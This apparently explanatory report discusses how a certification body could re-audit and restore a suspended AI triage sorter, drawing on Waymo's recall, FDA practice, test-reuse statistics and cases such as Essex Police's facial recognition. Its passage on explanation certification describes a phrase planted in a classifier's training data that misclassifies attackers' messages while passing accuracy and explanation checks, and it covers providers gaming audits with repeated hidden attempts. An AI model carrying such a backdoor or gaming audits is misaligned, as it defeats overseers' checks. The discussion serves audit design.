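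Random testing would have been a poor way to find the fault. Waymo provided half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days that included the 11 incidents, which is about 260,000 trips per incident. A tester choosing trips at random would need to observe about 780,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. Tests that put the cars in front of cones, closed ramps and police cars would be far more efficient, but the testers would have to think of an arrangement of cones that triggers the fault.

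Learning from incidents means that other people bear the risk first. It can also be slow, as when Waymo filed its recall over the missed hand signal more than six months after the crash. Incidents that somebody films also get more attention. The DMV acted five days after the incident on Interstate 280, although the closed-lane incidents had begun at least five weeks earlier. The three incidents on 9 November may have influenced the timing more than the video did, but the published accounts don't show which mattered more.

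### Where the comparison with language models fails

A freeway has fixed coordinates, and a car's software can compare its position with them many times a second. California can therefore require companies to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the domain. The clinic's provider couldn't honestly certify the same about messages that concern children, because parents send many of those messages from their own accounts.

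Restrictions defined on a map can also be imposed quickly. Since July 2026, robotaxi companies must certify that they can order their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials. The clinic could switch off the sorter or block a group of accounts just as quickly, but it can't define a topic as precisely as an area on a map. At best, it can send a new rule to an imperfect topic filter.

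Most of Waymo's domain is easy to map, but closed lanes are an exception. They change from day to day, and the car has to recognise them for itself. The fault was in this part of the domain, and most of a language model's domain is like it. The Waymo case therefore suggests that a restriction by topic would be unreliable for the clinic, even after the provider has improved its filter.

Outsiders can also see a driverless car fail. Road workers, police officers and passengers all noticed Waymos where they shouldn't have been, and anyone could film them. Nobody outside the clinic sees a wrong label, and the patient knows only that the reply was slow, which could also mean that the nurses were busy. A scheme that relied on outside complaints would miss most of the sorter's errors, so the clinic needs its logs, labelled samples and reference tests more than California needs their equivalents.

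Waymo also owns and operates all the recalled cars, so it could stop their freeway driving at once and update them all within two weeks. But the clinic's sorter involves at least two organisations, and perhaps a third that hosts the model. If the provider sells the same sorter to 50 clinics, it may not know which of them forward parents' messages. If a clinic runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, nobody else can update the model or switch it off.

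## Re-audit and return to service

California will let Waymo's cars back on freeways once the company shows that it has fixed them, and a certification body needs a similar procedure for suspended systems. Suppose the clinic's sorter got 176 of 200 "soon" messages right, later tests confirmed that it had got worse, and the certification body suspended its certificate. When the provider reports that it has repaired the sorter, the body has to check the repair in a re-audit.

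### What the re-audit must settle

The re-audit starts with the cause, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause can leave the fault in place. When a drug fails a laboratory test, the FDA expects the manufacturer's written record to include the actual or probable cause, any earlier occurrence and the corrective action. If the clinic's investigator found that a website update had been cutting off messages after 500 characters, retraining the model wouldn't help.

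*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warns that such faults can come from how a model interacts with other software, infrastructure or people. It asks auditors to retest the problem after the correction and to state which interactions they couldn't test. Here the tester would send long messages through the website and put the important symptom in the last sentence.

The old operating domain may also no longer fit. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, separates changes in a system from changes in its surroundings. If the surroundings now differ too much from those in the original tests, it proposes revising the domain or certifying the system again under the new conditions. Suppose the clinic has opened a diabetes service, and a fifth of its messages now concern insulin. Even if the sorter scores 94% on the kind of messages the clinic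 received last year, it may do worse on the current ones.

Finally, the next website update might shorten messages again, so the clinic needs a lasting safeguard, such as a program that compares the number of characters a patient sends with the number the sorter receives. FDA extends the investigation of a confirmed failure to other batches that may be affected, and the provider should likewise check its other clinics for the same fault.

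If the repair involved retraining, the body must test the exact model the clinic will use. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that some training runs from the same recipe can miss the required standard, and proposes stating the failure rate in advance.

### Why the old prompts can't measure the repair

Suppose the provider sees all 24 errors and adds half of them to the sorter's instructions, with the correct labels. The sorter could then reach the original pass mark of 188 on the old set and still get only 88% of new messages right.

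Eide and Holt would require the new test to include every confirmed failure. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests turning old test sets into validation sets, which developers use while they are still adjusting a model. The clinic's re-audit should therefore include reworded versions of the messages that caused the known errors, to check the repair, and new messages, to measure accuracy. The body should report the two results separately.

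Reusing a test does little damage in some settings. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers made new versions of well-known image tests and found little or no overfitting from repeated use of the originals. Models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. But scores generally fell on the new tests, which matters for a certificate because the sorter has to reach a fixed score, not just beat other models.

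### Passing by luck

A sorter can also pass a test on fresh messages by luck. Say the repair failed, the sorter's true accuracy is still 88%, and it must get at least 90% of 200 fresh messages right. Its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ (k = 180 to 200) C(200, k) × 0.88ᵏ × 0.12²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 22.7%

If the body allows three attempts, each with fresh messages, the chance of passing at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.227)³ ≈ 54%

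With ten attempts it would be 92%. The table shows the effect of a stricter mark or a larger test, for one urgency level.

| Pass mark | 88% accurate, one attempt | 88% accurate, three attempts | 94% accurate, one attempt | 94% accurate, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 22.7% | 54% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 184 of 200 | 4.6% | 13% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 186 of 200 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 78% | 99% |
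| 188 of 200 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 58% | 92% |
| 368 of 400 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The body could keep an unrepaired sorter's chance of passing below 5% by setting the pass mark at 184 and allowing one attempt, or at 186 and allowing three. Doubling the number of messages is better still, because it makes the body less likely either to pass an unrepaired sorter or to fail a repaired one.

The pass mark and the number of attempts allowed greatly affect how reliable a restored certificate is. Suppose half of all repairs bring accuracy back to 94% and the other half leave it at 88%. With a mark of 180 and three attempts, 35% of the sorters that regain their certificates would still be faulty, compared with about 5% with a mark of 184 and one attempt.

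A provider can also make extra attempts without calling them that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a company that privately enters 20 versions of a model in a public ranking and publishes only the best result. This raised the best score by about 50 points from a typical 1,200. If the clinic's provider tried 20 versions, each 88% accurate and with independent results, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would reach 184.

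The provider should therefore submit one version at a time, and the body should count every use of its messages as an attempt. Once a manufacturer has rejected a batch, however, FDA sets no limit on tests meant only to find the cause, and the clinic's provider could likewise run as many experiments as it wants on its own data.

### How many fresh messages this takes

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of examples needed when each of T attempts gets a new test set:

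n = T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in each accuracy estimate, and δ is the chance that any estimate is off by more than that. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, one attempt needs 738 messages and three need about 2,870 in total. This formula is conservative, like the other uses of Hoeffding's inequality, but even three tests of 400 messages would take 1,200 at each level. A clinic that receives ten urgent messages each working day gets only about 2,500 a year, and its regular tests use some of them. The body should therefore set aside a reserve of messages for re-audits before anything goes wrong.

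It could also reveal less about each result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a method for reusing test data safely. Before that, the only known safe approach was to collect a new set each time. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) note that existing methods need very large datasets, and study tests that tell the developer only "approved" or "not approved".

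This works because the developer learns so little. Three rounds of updates allow only seven possible submissions: one in the first round, two in the second, depending on the first result, and four in the third, depending on the first two. The body can divide its allowance for mistakes among these seven. Feng, Pennello and colleagues also passed on unused allowance after an approval, which let them approve substantially more good updates.

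A re-audit stops at the first pass, so only three versions matter. The body could use the same 200 secret messages for all three attempts, with a pass mark of 186, and an unrepaired sorter's chance of passing would be at most 3 × 1.46% ≈ 4.4%. But this limit holds only if the provider learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. The provider would get no help in finding its errors, and the body could not let it keep the messages that go through its servers.

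### Why a single pass or fail is weak evidence

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) shows how much a verdict can depend on which examples are in the test. Wagner built filters that decide whether a language model should answer a question. One filter was meant to stop questions with a false premise, such as why the sun goes round the earth. It was certified if Wagner could be 95% confident that the model would answer no more than 15% of such questions.

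Wagner repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each of four models, each time randomly splitting the same questions into groups for training, threshold setting, certification and a final check. The filter received a certificate in only 45 to 55 runs, depending on the model. A second procedure, which limited two kinds of error at once, produced certificates in 18 to 68 runs.

The certificates that the procedures issued were usually right. In the final check, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 4% of the runs certified by the first procedure and 6% of those certified by the second. Passing was therefore good evidence that the error rate was within the limit, but runs often failed only because the test was too small. In a separate run on a fifth model, the filter let through 8 of 77 false-premise questions and did not qualify for a certificate, then let through only 6 of 91 in the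 final check.

The verdict on a finished sorter should vary less than Wagner's results did, because Wagner retrained the filter in every run. But the clinic's original pass mark of 188 has the same weakness, since a sorter that is still 94% accurate often scores below it. A score of 182 is consistent with a true accuracy from 86% to 94%, so it doesn't show whether the repair worked. The body should publish the score and its confidence interval with the verdict, and run a larger test after a narrow failure if its rules allowed for one from the start.

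### Certifying explanations as well as predictions

A repair can also raise the score while introducing a new fault. For this reason, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August 2026 proposal, would let a system return to service only after it regains two certificates, one for its predictions and one for its explanations. An explanation here is a list of numbers measuring how strongly each word or feature affects the output, not a reason the model writes.

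For the first certificate, the system gives a set of possible labels, and the set must contain the right one at least 88% of the time. For the second, the auditor compares the current explanation profile, φ, with a reference profile, φ₀:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

S is 0 if the same features matter in the same proportions, and it must not exceed 0.20.

The argument for the second certificate is a short proof. Suppose one model gives message x the score s(x) and another gives it s(x) + W × v(x), where W is a large number and v(x) is 0 unless the message contains some rare feature. If no test message contains the feature, the two models give identical outputs on the test, and no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. At the clinic, a repair might teach the sorter to label as "routine" any message that mentions a certain brand of blood-pressure monitor. If none of the reference messages mention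 the brand, the sorter's accuracy score won't change.

The experiments support this concern better than they support the remedy. In one, the researchers planted a phrase in the training data of a simple text classifier. At the strongest setting, the phrase caused the classifier to misclassify 88% of an attacker's messages, up from 28%, while its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. S also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed under the limit of 0.20, so the faulty system would have kept both certificates.

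The method did worse on a language model, where S was at least 0.20 at every amount of training data tested. In the attacks on that model mentioned earlier, checking its explanations on ordinary messages also didn't reveal the planted phrase. The proposal also lists "refresh the explanation baseline" among the steps to recovery, so later checks could compare a faulty system with itself.

The clinic's certification body therefore shouldn't require the second certificate for return to service yet. It could instead change details that shouldn't matter, such as a patient's street or brand of monitor, and see whether the label changes.

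### Three ways back into service

After the re-audit, the body can restore the whole certificate, restore it for a narrower domain, or allow supervised operation for a trial period.

| | Full restoration | Narrower domain | Supervised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A known cause and a clear pass | A fault confined to a group that software can identify | A probable cause, or too few fresh messages |
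| Evidence needed first | Known errors corrected and a fresh test passed | A fresh test of the remaining domain | Known errors corrected and a working human check |
| Who bears most of the burden | Patients, who wait until the re-audit is complete | The excluded patients | Nurses, who do extra checking |

If the body looks at the sorter's scores for ten age groups and restores the certificate only for those that passed, some of them will have passed by chance. Wagner similarly warns that choosing a target after seeing which one succeeded voids the guarantee. The body should use the old results to choose the narrower domain, then test the sorter on new messages from that domain.

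Eide and Holt propose that supervised operation start with a person confirming every important output before it takes effect. The system then works under full supervision for a set period, and an audit of the cause and the repair determines whether it regains its authority. A system whose authorisation has been revoked must go through certification again. Eide and Holt specify a way back because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection instead of correcting faults. This reasoning is sound, but they have no test results for any of these steps.

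Nurses at the clinic already read every message, so a trial needs stricter checks than usual. They might have to read every message within two hours and, for a sample, record their own urgency level before seeing the sorter's. Collecting 200 urgent messages at ten a day would take four weeks. The clinic could also run the certified and repaired versions on the same live messages, much as *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) recommends before activating a new version. If the two versions disagreed on 5% of messages, a nurse would have ten a day to examine, but the comparison would miss errors that both versions make.

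When a sorter has lost only a little accuracy, the earlier calculation of waiting times supports a trial. Returning a sorter that is still only 88% accurate would delay urgent messages by about two minutes on average, while keeping a repaired one switched off would delay them by nearly 26 minutes. This holds only while nurses read everything promptly, and it doesn't apply to a sorter that has started to miss heart attacks.

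### Returns in practice

Essex Police, in England, last used its live facial recognition cameras on 26 August 2025. It paused their use after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that the force had to reduce these risks before using the cameras again.

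Cambridge researchers found that Essex Police's facial recognition cameras recognised 50.7% of the people on a watchlist, and were more likely to recognise men and Black participants. The National Physical Laboratory measured a recognition rate of 89% and found no statistically significant differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force believes a software update corrected the fault (Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*), so the two evaluations may have tested different versions.

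The force resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures of 353,000 faces scanned, 173 alerts and no false matches. These figures don't show whether the cameras recognise people on the watchlist equally well across groups, which was the original concern. Repeating the Cambridge test with the updated software would show this.

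Indonesia let the chatbot Grok return in February 2026, weeks after banning it over sexual content. AP's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* describes a written commitment from Grok's owner, restrictions on some features and strict supervision. The ministry said it would suspend access again if it found further violations, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026). Restoring service on the basis of promises is quick, but if the promises fail, the public is exposed to the fault before the regulator finds it.

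### Who pays for the delay

The provider normally pays for the repair, which can be expensive. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), researchers had to completely rebuild an emotion-recognition system before making the improvements that an assessment catalogue required. Computing time may be a small part of the cost of the audit itself. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of recipes like its own takes minutes to hours of computing. At the clinic, paying clinicians to label fresh messages would cost more.

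If the provider pays for each re-audit, it has a reason to test the repair properly first, but the certification body earns more by allowing more attempts. A fixed fee for a fixed number of attempts would avoid this problem.

The delay mostly affects patients and nurses, and existing rules do little to limit it. Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), lets an authority order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days. That deadline applies to the company and doesn't limit how long a re-audit may take. Under the scheme in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), work that auditors haven't yet been able to assess faces the same restrictions as work that failed, and restrictions normally stay in force during an appeal.

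The clinic's certificate should also set a deadline for the certification body, perhaps ten working days after the provider submits its repair. If the body misses it, the sorter could return to service under supervision, unless the suspension followed serious harm, an unauthorised capability or concealment.
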